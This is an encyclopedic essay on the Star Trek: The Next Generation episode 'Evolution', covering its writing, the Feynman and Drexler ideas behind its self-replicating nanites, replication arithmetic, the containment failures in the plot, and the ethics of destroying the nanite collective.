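# "Evolution" (Star Trek: The Next Generation, 1989): escaped nanites that become a collective intelligence

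## How the episode was written, and the ideas about nanotechnology behind it

"Evolution" is the first episode of the third season of *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, an American television series about a 24th-century starship crew. It first aired on 25 September 1989. Michael Piller wrote the script from a story he wrote with Michael Wagner, and Winrich Kolbe directed the episode. The trouble in it comes from nanites, which in the series are medical robots small enough to work inside a living cell.

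Captain Jean-Luc Picard's ship, the *Enterprise*, is carrying the astrophysicist Dr. Paul Stubbs to observe a stellar explosion that happens once every 196 years. Before Stubbs can launch his probe, the ship's systems begin to fail. Wesley Crusher, a teenage acting ensign and son of the ship's doctor, Beverly Crusher, has let two nanites escape from a school project. They have multiplied in the ship's computer core and become a collective intelligence. Stubbs kills many of them with gamma radiation, and they retaliate. Worf, the security officer, suggests exterminating them, and Picard has decided to do so when the android Data makes contact with them. Data then lets them speak through his body. The nanites make peace, help rebuild the core in time for Stubbs's experiment and leave for a planet of their own.

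The episode's nanites came from ideas that had reached the popular press about three years earlier. The human side of the story came more from Piller, who was new to the series. He had a story about nanites and looked for a character it could be about.

### Small machines, from Feynman to Drexler

Histories of nanotechnology usually start with a talk that the physicist Richard Feynman gave at Caltech on 29 December 1959. The printed version, *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom* (Feynman, 1960), begins with a calculation that all 24 volumes of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would fit on the head of a pin if shrunk 25,000 times. Each dot in the pictures would still be about 32 atoms across, so no law of physics rules this out. Living cells are tiny, yet they manufacture substances and move around, and Feynman saw no reason why people could not build an object "that maneuvers at that level."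 Small movable machines "may or may not be useful," he said, but "they surely would be fun to make." He later described a use suggested by his friend Albert Hibbs, in which a patient would swallow a small mechanical surgeon that would travel through the blood vessels to the heart and operate there. Other machines might stay in the body to help a failing organ.

The swallowed surgeon is close to what the nanites are built for, but another remark in the talk is closer to what they become. Feynman expected that computers with millions of times more elements could make judgments and would have "new qualitative features." This partly resembles emergence, in which a group gains an ability that no member has and no designer put there. The resemblance is only partial because Feynman was imagining a machine that engineers build for the purpose.

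A television writer in 1989 probably did not get the idea from Feynman, though. In *Apostolic Succession* (2005), the anthropologist Chris Toumey reports that scientific papers cited Feynman's talk three times in the 1960s, four times in the 1970s, and fewer than ten times in any year before 1992. The inventors of the scanning tunneling microscope, the instrument that first let people see and push single atoms, told Toumey that the talk had no influence on them. According to Toumey, a popular 1986 book by the engineer K. Eric Drexler got large numbers of people interested in the idea.

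In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler distinguishes two ways of making things. Bulk technology, which includes everything from chipped flint to silicon chips, handles atoms in large numbers; even a single transistor of the time held trillions of them. Molecular technology would handle atoms and molecules one at a time. Drexler also called it "nanotechnology" because molecules measure a few nanometers, or billionths of a meter.

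The argument that this is possible rests on biology, because cells already contain molecular machines. The ribosome, for instance, builds proteins by following instructions on a strand of RNA, which Drexler took as proof that a machine of that size can follow a program. The T4 phage, a virus, sticks to a bacterium, punches a hole in it and injects DNA, which then directs the cell's machinery to make more viruses. Drexler expected engineers to learn to design proteins, use them as motors and bearings, and eventually build robot arms that could handle individual molecules. The weak point, which Drexler admitted in the book, was that nobody in 1986 could reliably predict how a long protein chain would fold, let alone design one to fold as wanted. He answered that engineers could choose designs that fold predictably, so they would not need to predict how natural proteins fold.

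The scheme centers on the assembler, a machine that builds other things molecule by molecule. The technical survey *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* explains that an assembler would push molecules together by physical force, whereas ordinary chemistry relies on them meeting in a solution. Drexler did not think assemblers could build everything, but an assembler that can build another assembler can self-replicate, making copies of itself from the material around it. *Nanotechnology Critique* (1990), a skeptical article, described assemblers as a few hundred atoms across, with single atoms for gear teeth, and compared Drexler's book to a manifesto.

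Medicine was the most attractive use, and here the line to the series is short. Drexler had been promoting "cell repair machines" since before the book. In a talk at a life-extension festival in May 1985, Drexler (1985), in *Molecular Technology and Cell Repair Machines*, offered them as a way for people to live indefinitely in perfect health. The case for them went in steps, which Drexler (1985), in *Cell Repair Machines II*, sets out:

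- Parts of a cell move around inside it, so molecular machinery can travel there.
- Biologists push needles into cells and operate on chromosomes, and the cells sometimes survive, so a device can get in without doing permanent damage.
- Molecular machines can identify molecular structures, take them apart and put them back together.
- Add a computer to direct the work, and nothing essential seems to be missing.

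The argument depends heavily on its last step. It shows that each operation is possible somewhere, but not that one device could do them all. It was still persuasive enough to reach magazines. An *Omni* article from November 1986, quoted in the m0vie blog's 2014 review of the episode, described machines that would enter tissues, destroy bacteria and cancer cells, and check DNA for errors. *Cell Repair Machines III* (1988), from Drexler's own Foresight Institute, described microscopic devices roaming through cells and tissues to diagnose what was wrong. These devices are essentially nanites, a name the series adopted in "Evolution," according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction.

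The same book warned of what could happen if self-copying machines got loose and could live on ordinary matter. If one machine copies itself, and every copy does the same, forty rounds of doubling produce more than a trillion machines. In a passage that the survey *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reproduces, Drexler describes artificial "plants" that crowd out real ones and tough artificial "bacteria" that spread like pollen and reduce all life on Earth to dust within days. "We cannot afford certain kinds of accidents with replicating assemblers," he wrote. This became known as the gray goo problem. Writers had worried about machines that breed in every decade since the 1910s, according to the same survey. Drexler's book was the first to discuss safeguards for such machines at the molecular scale.

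Drexler later played the danger down. A news report, *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), covers a paper in which he argued that molecular manufacturing doesn't need self-replicating machines, although runaway ones remain physically possible. Whether anyone can build the underlying technology is still disputed, and Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization, found little consensus on it. When Piller wrote the episode in 1989, Drexler's original warning still stood.

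Nanotechnology was also a very new subject. Seattle hosted a small regional conference on it in February 1989. The physicist John Cramer described the conference in *Report on Nanocon 1* (Cramer, 1989), a column for the science fiction magazine *Analog* that he submitted in March, about ten weeks before the first outline of "Evolution." The Foresight Institute held its first conference in late October, a month after the broadcast, and drew 150 people, according to *1989*, the institute's later history of the event.

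"Evolution" takes the medical robot that works inside cells from the hopeful writing about nanotechnology, and the accident with machines that copy themselves and consume what they find from gray goo. Its one change is that the machines become intelligent. Gray goo is mindless, and Drexler's "bacteria" would be dangerous without intelligence because they consume and multiply so fast. The closest parallel to the nanites' collective mind is in the foreword to *Engines of Creation*, where the computer scientist Marvin Minsky imagines assembling intelligent machines out of trillions of tiny processors. Minsky's machines would be intelligent by design, whereas the nanites become intelligent by accident as they copy themselves out of control. It is not clear whether Piller or Wagner had read Drexler, but they could have found the ideas they borrowed in *Omni*.

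### From dust mites to nanites

The original premise may not have involved nanotechnology. According to Memory Alpha, a fan-written *Star Trek* encyclopedia, scientific consultant David Krieger says the plot was first about dust mites that had become sentient and were flying around the *Enterprise* in miniature aircraft. By this account, Krieger laughed out loud when he first read the idea and objected to it, and the mites were replaced with nanites, which were more plausible.

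This account comes from Krieger and reflects well on Krieger, so it deserves some caution. Piller's published recollections do not settle the matter, because they begin when Piller already "had this story about nanites," and the dust mites could have been considered and dropped before then.

If Krieger is right, the objection improved the story as well as making it more plausible. Dust mites would have had to evolve minds, then learn engineering, then build aircraft, and nothing in biology would have sped that up. Nanites already have tools, and once they can copy themselves, their generations can be as short as the plot requires. They also have makers, and handlers who are supposed to keep them contained, so someone aboard the ship can be to blame for what they do, as nobody would be with dust mites. A story about Wesley needed that. Krieger mentions only plausibility as the reason for the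 change, so the other benefits may have been luck.

The writing went quickly. Memory Alpha dates the first draft of the story outline to 31 May 1989 and the revised final draft of the script to 24 July, just under eight weeks later. The episode aired nine weeks after that.

Rick Sternbach and Michael Okuda, of the series' art department, also gave technical advice, in memos to the production team about the science in its scripts. One of these dealt with "Evolution." On 30 December 2025, Sternbach discussed it and other memos on The Trek Files (2025), a podcast about documents from the making of *Star Trek*. The podcast's notes describe the memo in one line, as covering nanotechnology, AI behavior and "micro-replication systems," and Memory Alpha's listing repeats that line. According to the notes, such memos helped shape the direction of key episodes. That may well be true of "Evolution,"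 but a list of topics doesn't show which ideas in the finished script came from Sternbach and Okuda. The collective intelligence could have been their idea, or Krieger's, or part of Piller and Wagner's story from the beginning.

### Stubbs as Wesley in forty years

Piller had been a television journalist and a network censor before writing for the detective series *Simon & Simon*. He got the invitation to *Star Trek* through a friend, Maurice Hurley, who had run the writing staff the year before. Wagner, who co-wrote the story, was running the staff by then.

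Piller says the nanites came first, in remarks that the m0vie blog reprints from *Captains' Logs*, a book of interviews about the series. He then got to know the visiting scientist and realized that "the scientist is Wesley in forty years," if Wesley stays clever and dedicated with not much else in his life. Their relationship would make the story more human and let Wesley grow, perhaps even toward having a girlfriend. It also helped with Beverly Crusher, who was returning to the series after a year's absence and needed something to do. Piller had her worry that "My son is not having a normal childhood."

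The script develops this mostly through Stubbs, who has been inspecting his probe for twenty years and says he would rather die than leave before the explosion. In sickbay, Stubbs asks whether Wesley does anything besides work. Beverly is confident that he does, but Wesley explains that he spends most of his time studying. She asks Picard about the year she missed. When Picard starts to praise how hard Wesley works, she cuts him off, because she wants to hear about her son rather than his job performance. When she finally tells Wesley that he has taken on too much, he answers that he has done everything anyone asked of him, and that she was not there to see it.

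Stubbs treats Wesley as someone like himself. Stubbs has played whole seasons of baseball in his head, from memory of the statistics, as a reward for his patience. "Men like us do not need holodecks, Wesley," he says, referring to the ship's rooms for simulated worlds. He means it as a compliment, but to a viewer who has been listening to Beverly, it will sound more like a description of a problem.

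Ambition also drives the events in the computer core, which ties the human plot to the technical one. The nanites get out because Wesley, who is overworked, falls asleep while working through the night. Stubbs fires on them, killing some, because he is obsessed with his life's work and they stand in its way. He shows where Wesley's habits might lead while making Wesley's mistake much worse. Piller does not spell out this last connection in his recollections, but the plot depends on it.

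An early cut of the episode, which a collector put online in 2013, made the comparison even more strongly. Memory Alpha lists the deleted scenes. In one, Wesley reveals that he has read everything Stubbs published. In another, he runs into people his own age on their way to ski on the holodeck, and in a third, Stubbs gets defensive about an unauthorized biography. The broadcast version keeps the resolution Piller had wanted, in which Wesley walks into the ship's lounge with a girl and Beverly is delighted for a few seconds before she starts asking who the girl is.

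The emphasis on character left less room for the nanites. They do not speak until the last of the five acts, which also has to cover the reconciliation of a mother and son and a star about to explode. Piller had reservations about how the episode turned out.

The script nevertheless made Piller's career on the series. He drew on his own love of baseball for the baseball speech, which refers to the 1951 playoff between the Brooklyn Dodgers and the New York Giants. The executive producer, Rick Berman, also loved the game, and Piller recalled that the speech "hit him right between the eyes." When Wagner left after the first few episodes of the season, Piller became head writer, largely because of "Evolution." Ronald D. Moore, who wrote under him, remembered being told that every episode had to be about somebody on the bridge, not just the aliens of the week.

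## How two nanites escaped, multiplied and took over the ship

For a course in advanced genetics, Wesley tests whether two nanites, which normally work alone, can combine their skills and become more useful by working together. He takes a pair from sickbay's genetics supplies, and the pair does so. He then stays up all night to collect his final data, falls asleep, and wakes to find the container open. When he explains this to Guinan, who runs the ship's lounge, she replies, "So you made better nanites," as quoted in Doux Reviews' *Star Trek The Next Generation* (2015).

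The episode never shows how the two nanites get from the lab to the computer core. Once there, they consume its memory crystals, use the material to make copies of themselves and teach one another new skills. The cooperation Wesley was testing continues after the escape among a growing number of nanites.

### Why the crew are slow to find the cause

The first sign of trouble comes as the *Enterprise* nears the launch point for Stubbs's probe. The ship lurches, throws Stubbs across the bridge and drifts toward a mass of stellar matter. The shields will not rise, and the inertial dampers, which normally protect the crew from sudden changes in speed, do not respond. With thirty seconds left, the crew get the shields up by manual override, and the chief engineer, Geordi La Forge, throws the engines into reverse. Data then reports that all systems are normal, and the computer has no record of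 a malfunction.

More faults of the same kind follow. In sickbay, a food slot, which makes meals and drinks, keeps pouring water into a full glass while the computer reports that it is working properly. La Forge's analysis of the computer's data shows nothing unusual. The sensors then show a ship of the Borg, a hostile race of cyborgs, approaching and opening fire, but the viewscreen shows empty space. After a few moments the ship disappears from the sensors. The computer starts reciting chess moves, and doors open and close for no reason.

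The crew struggles to find the problem because they rely on the computer to check itself. A core with pieces missing could give false reports without anyone intending it, and nothing in the plot suggests that the nanites are hiding. The faults also come and go, so the ship seems fine after each emergency. Data argues against the right explanation, saying that the system corrects itself and that no starship has had a complete systems failure in seventy-nine years. The novelist Keith DeCandido points out in *Evolution*, his review of the episode for Reactor, that Data's own ship had one the year before, in the episode "Contagion."

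La Forge makes progress only when he magnifies a cross-section of the core's circuits and finds them disintegrating, as if "somebody had climbed in there and started taking it apart." This image also comes through a computer, but it shows the circuits themselves, while the earlier checks relied on the core's own reports.

### Wesley's delay

Wesley is standing next to La Forge and seems to guess the cause. He hurries back to the lab, scans the container and leaves looking worried. Instead of telling La Forge, he goes to the empty lounge and starts setting traps along the wall. Doux Reviews questions how a nanite trap would work, and the episode does not explain. Guinan catches him, hears his confession and compares him to Dr. Frankenstein. He asks her not to tell anyone and says he will do it himself.

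The first officer, William Riker, orders a manual restart, the engines come back and the crew try to launch the probe again. This time the shuttlebay doors do not open, and "The Stars and Stripes Forever" blares over every channel until Picard cuts the power to the bridge. Wesley tells his mother what he has done only after a trap has caught a nanite and she has found him examining it. The official synopsis, which TrekCore reprints, leaves out Guinan and has Wesley confide in his mother, which makes him seem more forthcoming than he is in Memory Alpha's scene-by-scene account.

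Wesley waited because his suspicion was embarrassing and he wanted to be sure. But a suspicion was all La Forge needed, since he already had the damaged circuits and lacked only an explanation for them. Picard made the second launch attempt without knowing something that two people aboard could have told him.

### The safeguards that failed or were missing

The blogger Dennis Jerz, in *Evolution (ST:TNG Rewatch, Season Three, Episode 1)*, on Jerz's Literacy Weblog, notes that the crew had already faced random malfunctions and tiny machine-based life forms in earlier episodes, and expects them to have protocols by now, such as isolating systems or rebooting. Rebooting would probably not have helped. Riker's restart is close to a test of it, and the very next command fails, because a restart does not replace circuits that something has eaten. The complaint about isolation is a better one. Counting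 everything, quite a lot went wrong:

- The nanites' design should have limited them. According to Star Trek: Freedom's Wiki's *Nanite*, a fan-written entry, nanites can operate only inside the nuclei of cells, and their users generally keep them switched off in storage. Wesley's pair were running, and they went on running outside any cell.
- Nothing stopped a nanite from building another nanite. A surgical robot has no need to do this, so a block on it would have cost nothing.
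- A student took medical robots from the ship's supplies for homework, and no teacher or doctor seems to have been watching the experiment.
- Wesley ran it alone overnight, with nobody to take over when he got tired.
- The container could stand open without setting off an alarm.
- No barrier kept something that small from getting from a lab into the computer core, on which nearly every other system depended.
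- The crew had no way of checking the computer that did not go through the computer.
- Wesley kept quiet, and Guinan let him.
- Stubbs, a civilian who had just argued for killing the nanites, could walk into the core with a radiation weapon.

Wesley blames the open container. The lack of a safeguard against the nanites copying themselves seems more serious, because people often leave containers open, and two escaped nanites that could not multiply would have been a minor nuisance.

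### What the crew try, and what Stubbs does

Once Wesley has confessed, he shows the senior officers how nanites absorb a memory crystal and replicate. Stubbs proposes killing them. Picard refuses for the time being and sets Wesley and Data to work on something gentler. By the end of the third act, the people on board have tried five things:

| Measure | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wesley's traps | Time that he spends working alone | One nanite, enough to prove the cause |
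| Restarting the ship's systems | Very little | The engines return, but other systems keep failing |
| Bypassing damaged sections | A shrinking amount of usable computer | Some extra time while the nanites keep spreading |
| Weak gamma bursts | Slow work, with no deaths intended | Unknown, because Stubbs interrupts |
| Stubbs's strong gamma burst | The death of every nanite in the upper core | The survivors turn on the crew |

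The deadline explains much of this. When the episode opens, the star is about eighteen hours from exploding, and Stubbs will not live to see it happen again, so any cure that takes longer is useless to him. He also thinks of the nanites as "machines with a screw loose," so he sees no harm in killing them.

Picard has a different reason to hurry. The blast will catch the ship if its systems are down when the star explodes. He can avoid that by leaving, and after the second launch fails he tells La Forge to get the ship out of the system, over Stubbs's protests. But the deadline had affected Picard's judgment too. He made that second attempt after recording in his log that something had clearly tampered with the core. Without an experiment to save, it would have been sensible to back away from the star after the first fault and take the core apart at leisure.

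Data, La Forge and Wesley are using weak bursts to slow the nanites when Stubbs climbs into the core and asks whether they have tried a high-level charge. Data answers that it would kill the nanites. Stubbs says "I know" and fires, killing every nanite in the upper core before the others pull him away.

Nitrogen oxide soon reaches toxic levels on the bridge, and Riker has to override the air handler by hand to clear it. Lights and consoles go on and off until Picard sends Stubbs to his quarters, and the systems recover as Stubbs leaves the bridge. Later, as Stubbs is falling asleep, the terminals in his room go dark. A bolt of electricity climbs the wall, enters the food replicator and strikes him. The guard outside hears him scream but cannot open the door, and a second later Stubbs staggers out. After this, Picard decides to irradiate the nanites himself.

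The early cut of the episode made the nanites look more aggressive. In one deleted scene, a faulty replicator electrocutes a nurse in the second act, well before anyone has fired on them. Without that scene, the shock to Stubbs is the only direct assault on anyone aboard, according to TrekCore's *Five more deleted scenes from TNG S3’s “Evolution”!* That is true only if the gas doesn't count, though it endangered everyone on the bridge, including people who had tried to protect the nanites.

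### Could two machines multiply that fast?

Drexler's *Engines of Creation* includes an example of runaway copying that offers a rough test of the plot. Drexler imagined a machine of about a billion atoms that could place a million atoms a second and so copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or just under seventeen minutes. He calculated that one such machine would become more than 68 billion in ten hours, and that the machines would weigh a ton in less than a day. Both figures check out. Ten hours allows 36 doublings, and 2³⁶ is about 68.7 billion. If the atoms are carbon, the total passes a metric ton at the 66th doubling, after 18 hours and 20 minutes.

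For Wesley's two nanites, with eighteen hours until the explosion, the sum goes like this:

- Eighteen hours is 64,800 seconds, enough for 64 complete doublings.
- Two machines become 2 × 2⁶⁴, or about 3.7 × 10¹⁹.
- A billion carbon atoms weigh about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kilograms, so all the machines together weigh roughly 740 kilograms.

Nearly all of that mass appears at the end. The nanites would weigh less than 3 milligrams after ten hours and about 0.7 kilograms after fifteen. This fits what the crew experience, with odd faults at first and then a ship that is falling apart. It also makes Wesley's delay look worse, since the nanites multiply about twelvefold every hour at this rate.

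By the same arithmetic, weak bursts work better than a single strong one. If the crew act after fifteen hours and weak bursts double the copying time for the last three, the nanites end up weighing about 23 kilograms. If a strong burst instead kills half of them and the rest carry on at full speed, they end up at about 370 kilograms, because the survivors make up the loss in seventeen minutes. A single burst would have to kill about 97 percent of them to do as well as the weak ones. These inputs are guesses, since the episode doesn't say how much the weak bursts slow the nanites or what share of them live in the upper core. But the nanites double so quickly that an attack has to kill nearly all of them to make much difference, and Stubbs's attack reaches only part of the core.

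All of this assumes that material and energy are unlimited, and that every machine can find fresh atoms of the right kind, get rid of its waste heat and never break down. Drexler also cautioned that the supply could run out. A real colony would slow down long before it reached 740 kilograms, as the machines in the middle ran short of material.

Freedom's Wiki also gives each nanite gigabytes of mechanical memory, which is more than a billion atoms can hold. In his 1959 talk, Feynman allowed 125 atoms per bit, so one gigabyte, or eight billion bits, would take a trillion atoms for the memory alone. At a million atoms a second, a nanite would need more than eleven days to make its first copy, and the star would have exploded long before then. A thousand arms working at once would bring the time back down to 1,000 seconds, but the final mass would then be about 740 metric tons. So the speed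 in the episode isn't impossible, but it needs a much faster builder than the one in Drexler's example.

Drexler later played down gray goo in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), written with Chris Phoenix. They argued that nanotechnology-based factories would not need to move around, live off natural resources or mutate, and that someone would have to build a dangerous replicator deliberately, with great difficulty and little reason to try. The argument can't settle much, because nobody had built such machines, but it suggests where the episode's engineering is weakest. A medical nanite has to be able to move, but it doesn't need to eat computer parts or copy itself, and the script has no explanation for why Wesley's two can do either.

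### From many machines to one mind

Even if the copying works, it explains only why there are so many nanites. Stubbs makes this point in the briefing when he says that what they are seeing is no stranger than a virus reproducing. In the plot, two nanites work together, which leads them to reproduce, improve and eventually become sentient. DeCandido comments, "Heckuva leap, that." Jerz points out that viewers have to accept that the nanites develop a civilization with language, aesthetics and ethics within hours.

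The language is the easiest of these to defend. Data reports that the nanites learn and adapt as they communicate, and they speak by manipulating his verbal programs, so they don't have to invent English. The rest is harder to defend. After ten hours at Drexler's rate, the nanites would outnumber the neurons in a human brain, but a brain depends on how its neurons connect, and copying a machine billions of times does not connect the copies in any useful way.

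Ordinary evolution doesn't fill the gap either. It needs copies that differ, and the better ones must leave more descendants. Sixty-four doublings is only sixty-four generations, which for humans would go back about 1,600 years. The episode's mechanism is closer to teaching, in which a nanite passes on what it learns to the others. That could be much faster than waiting for lucky copying errors, and it follows from Wesley's experiment. It still doesn't explain how a surgical robot learns anything worth teaching, or how many skilled robots become a single intelligence. Doux Reviews suggests that the nanites may have had the potential all along, and might have evolved even if Wesley had stayed awake. This makes the leap smaller, but then it is odd that nobody had noticed such potential in a standard medical tool.

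Real groups of machines have shown something like the first step. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) ran a naming game among groups of 24 to 200 AI agents, each a copy of a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. In each round, two agents picked a name from a list, gaining points if they matched and losing points if they didn't. Agents could remember only their own recent rounds and weren't told they belonged to a larger group, yet whole groups settled on one name. Some groups also favored particular names even though agents tested alone did not, so studying one agent would not have predicted what the group did. No designer put that order there, but the researchers had set up the game to reward agreement, the models already had language from their training, and the groups produced only a shared choice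 of name. The nanites would also need to develop aims of their own, and the experiment gives no sign of a group doing that.

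## Whether the nanites may be killed, and the settlement they reach

The crew has to decide what to do with the nanites before anyone knows whether they have a mind. The argument begins when Stubbs proposes killing them in the briefing after Wesley's confession, and it continues until Data makes contact with them.

One of Stubbs's two arguments is that the nanites are manufactured. "You can't have a civilization of computer chips!" he says, according to Memory Alpha, and he tells Beverly Crusher that he has watched them being built in Dakar, Senegal. The crew of the original *Star Trek* of the 1960s would have accepted this argument. They routinely destroyed intelligent machines without remorse, as Ex Astris Scientia's *Artificial Lifeforms*, a fan-written survey, points out. But it is a poor argument to make in front of Data, who was also built. It also doesn't apply to most of the nanites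 on the ship, because the factory made only two of them and the nanites made the rest.

Stubbs's other argument is better, and within its limits it works. Beverly asks how he explains the copying Wesley has just shown them. He answers that it is no stranger than watching a virus reproduce, and a virus is at least a life form. Then he starts asking how many diseases she has destroyed in her career. If a doctor may kill a virus, she can't object to killing a machine just because it copies itself.

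Picard interrupts before Beverly can answer. Earlier in the briefing, she said that the nanites work together and teach each other new skills, which no virus does. This difference weakens Stubbs's comparison, but she hasn't explained why something that learns shouldn't be exterminated. Picard doesn't explain this either. He says he cannot exterminate something that may or may not be intelligent, and reminds Stubbs that there is still time.

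After toxic gas reaches the bridge, Worf says the ship is at risk, so extermination may be the only option. DeCandido, in Reactor, finds this more sensible coming from Worf than from Stubbs, because Worf is worried about everyone aboard and Stubbs about his experiment. Worf's argument also doesn't depend on what the nanites are. Most people accept that you may kill in self-defense even when the attacker is plainly a person, so Worf could be right even if Beverly is right about everything. But his argument requires that there be no other way, and when he makes it, nobody has yet tried talking to the nanites.

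### Life, intelligence and moral standing

The characters shift between asking whether the nanites are alive, whether they are intelligent, and whether they have moral standing, meaning that their interests count for their own sake. Something can have one of these properties and lack another. A bacterium is alive, but hardly anyone worries about its interests. Data is intelligent, but whether he is alive depends on the definition. A newborn baby's interests count fully, even though it can't reason about much.

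Whether the nanites are alive matters least in deciding whether they may be killed. They feed and reproduce, which is enough for some definitions of life. NASA's working definition also requires Darwinian evolution, and the nanites seem to improve mostly by teaching. But Stubbs's comparison to a virus shows that even being alive by every definition wouldn't protect them.

Data offers the most direct evidence that the nanites are intelligent. He says that they interfered with life support in direct response to Stubbs's attack on the upper core, and that it is difficult to see this as anything other than retaliation. But Stubbs had just fired radiation into a failing computer that controlled the air supply, so the gas could have been another malfunction. Even if the nanites were responding to the attack, that would be weak evidence of a civilization, since wasps also defend themselves by stinging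 people who hit their nest.

The electric shock to Stubbs is much stronger evidence. It strikes the one man who has killed nanites, in his own quarters, behind a door that his guard can't open. The *Enterprise* carries roughly a thousand people, so a fault that hit somebody at random would hit Stubbs about one time in a thousand. The early cut, in which a replicator electrocutes a nurse before anyone has fired on the nanites, would have weakened this evidence, because Stubbs might have been only the second person to meet a faulty replicator. Even so, picking out an enemy shows only that the nanites can recognize and remember him, not that anything matters to them.

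For the many philosophers who follow Jeremy Bentham in asking whether a being can suffer, moral standing depends on that last point. Nobody in the briefing asks this about the nanites. An early cut of the episode came closer. In it, the ship's counselor, Deanna Troi, who can sense emotions, detects "emotional growth" in them. TrekCore calls the scene silly and is glad it was removed, because Troi can't sense anything from Data, a far more advanced machine. That is a fair objection on grounds of consistency. But the scene was also the only direct sign that the nanites feel anything before they speak, and without it the case for sparing them rests on their intelligence.

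The crew had dealt with a similar problem in "Home Soil," which aired in February 1988. Engineers preparing a supposedly lifeless planet for settlers unknowingly threaten a microscopic crystalline life form, which kills one of them and, once aboard the *Enterprise*, takes over the computer. Eruditorum Press' *Adapt to serve nature or become extinct*, a critical essay on "Evolution," says the two episodes share a "what measure is a non-human?" plot. Reactor's *Star Trek* (2011), a recap from its rewatch series, says the crew in "Home Soil" takes self-replication as proof of life and an attempt to communicate as proof of intelligence.

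By those tests, the nanites are alive from the briefing onward, but they don't count as intelligent until the last act, because they don't try to talk to anyone before Data approaches them. The intelligence test is flawed because a mind that doesn't know you exist, or doesn't know that you can talk, will fail it. "Home Soil" also gives the crew an easier solution. Its creatures need light for energy, so the crew turns down the lights until the creatures agree to a truce. The weak gamma bursts might have forced a similar truce in "Evolution" if Stubbs hadn't interrupted them.

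### Picard's order

In sickbay, Picard says he cannot believe the attack on Stubbs was arbitrary. Stubbs grabs him, begs for protection, and asks him to kill the nanites. Picard then goes to the bridge and tells Riker he has decided to irradiate them.

Picard changes his mind at an odd moment. He had spared the nanites because they might be intelligent, and he decides to destroy them because of an attack that makes it much more likely that they are. Worf is readying the gamma pulse generators when Data reports that he has made contact, so Picard never has to carry out his decision, and nobody asks him about it afterward.

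If Picard's principle was that nobody may ever exterminate a possible mind, he abandoned it. More charitably, he may have meant that when you're unsure whether something is a mind, you shouldn't destroy it while you have another way to keep people safe. That reading fits his remark to Stubbs that there was still time, and it makes his order defensible, but only if the other ways had run out.

It's not clear that they had. The nanites' quarrel seemed to be with Stubbs, since the bridge systems recovered when he left. Picard could have tried moving Stubbs off the ship, going back to the weak bursts, or giving Data more time. But the nanites had already put poison in the air of the bridge, there were families aboard, and Picard had no way of knowing that the nanites would stop at Stubbs. If he had waited for proof that everyone was about to die, it might have come too late to save them. The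 order still looks premature, because the new danger was to one man and Data was still working on the translator.

The size of the loss is also hard to judge, because the nanites are many machines and perhaps one mind. Suppose that waiting adds a 10 percent risk of losing the ship, with a thousand people aboard, and that there is a 10 percent chance that the nanites have moral standing. Waiting then adds 100 expected deaths. If the nanites are a single mind, killing them causes a tenth of an expected death, and Picard should fire. If there are a billion nanites and each counts separately, killing them causes 100 million expected deaths, and he should wait even if that means losing the ship. These numbers are invented, but how you count a collective intelligence, which the crew never discusses, matters more than any plausible change to the percentages.

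People now disagree similarly about real AI systems. Jeff Sebo and Robert Long (2023) argue in *Moral Consideration for AI Systems by 2030* that we should give some moral weight to any being with a non-negligible chance of being conscious, and that some AI systems will meet this standard by 2030. This resembles Picard's principle, although giving a being some weight is much weaker than a ban on killing it. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic, which says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward them. Business Standard (October 2026) reported in *Can AI 'feel' pain?* that the ban applies only in extreme cases. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argues that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer, which is roughly Stubbs's position. He also makes an argument closer to Worf's,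 which TechSpot (December 2026) reports in *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings, but Microsoft's AI chief thinks that's a dangerous mistake*: models that learn in training that their welfare matters will be very hard to control. That could be true whether or not they are conscious. However, users give up very little under a ban on needless cruelty, whereas Picard was risking his ship.

### The negotiation

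Right after sending Stubbs to his quarters, Picard asks Data about communicating with the nanites. Data suggests modifying the circuitry of the universal translator, the device that lets the crew talk to aliens. At first he makes no progress. After he reaches them, the nanites learn and adapt during the exchange, and Riker brings Stubbs to the bridge to apologize.

Data then offers to let the nanites enter his neural network and speak through him, which would make the conversation easier and require only their basic skills. Worf objects that nanites in control of a senior officer would be an even greater threat. He has a point, since Data is very strong and knows the ship's systems thoroughly. Picard asks whether the crew could get the nanites out again. Data calls the plan an enormous risk, but says it would show trust. Picard agrees, and Data sends the nanites a diagram of the route they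 should take.

Data's offer is useful because it puts him at risk. The nanites have no reason to believe what the crew tells them, because the last people to work on the core included a man who killed all the nanites in its upper part. But Data is putting himself in their power, which the crew would be unlikely to allow if it were planning another attack. The nanites also take a risk by sending some of their number into a body they know only from a diagram.

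In the computer core, the nanites look around through Data's eyes and remark on the humans' strange appearance. They ask why the crew attacked them. Picard answers that one side mistook the other's actions for an attack. The nanites explain that they were looking for raw materials to make copies of themselves and meant no harm. Great Books Guy (2026), a review blog, compares this to the *Enterprise*'s own mission of exploration. The comparison favors the nanites, since they were taking the materials from someone else's computer, though they had no way of knowing that.

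Picard's answer isn't quite honest, because Stubbs did not fire out of a misunderstanding. He knew that a strong burst would kill the nanites, and he wanted it to. He admits this a moment later, when he apologizes for the deaths and explains that he was protecting his life's work. He also puts himself at the nanites' mercy. It is hard to know how sincere he is, because Picard told him to apologize and the nanites have already electrocuted him once.

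Picard then proposes ending the conflict, saying, "Mistakes were made on both sides." The nanites agree and ask to move because the ship is too confining. In the official synopsis on TrekCore, they refuse a cease-fire earlier, but this probably comes from dialogue that the producers cut. According to TrekCore, the cut helped because, without talk of a cease-fire, the nanites seem less like an enemy to placate and more like an intelligence to negotiate with.

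A less flattering reading of the negotiation is that both sides act out of self-interest. The nanites control the air supply, the computer and now Data, and the crew has gamma generators ready to fire, so both have good reason to make peace whatever they think of each other's moral standing. In the crew's favor, Picard had refused at the briefing to exterminate the nanites, before they had retaliated against anyone. He might have treated a harmless collective intelligence just as well, though the episode never shows him dealing with one.

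### What the settlement leaves out

Picard gives the terms in three sentences of his log. Stubbs has used his influence to have the planet Kavis Alpha IV designated the home of the nanite civilization. The nanites have left Data unharmed and helped rebuild the core in time for the experiment.

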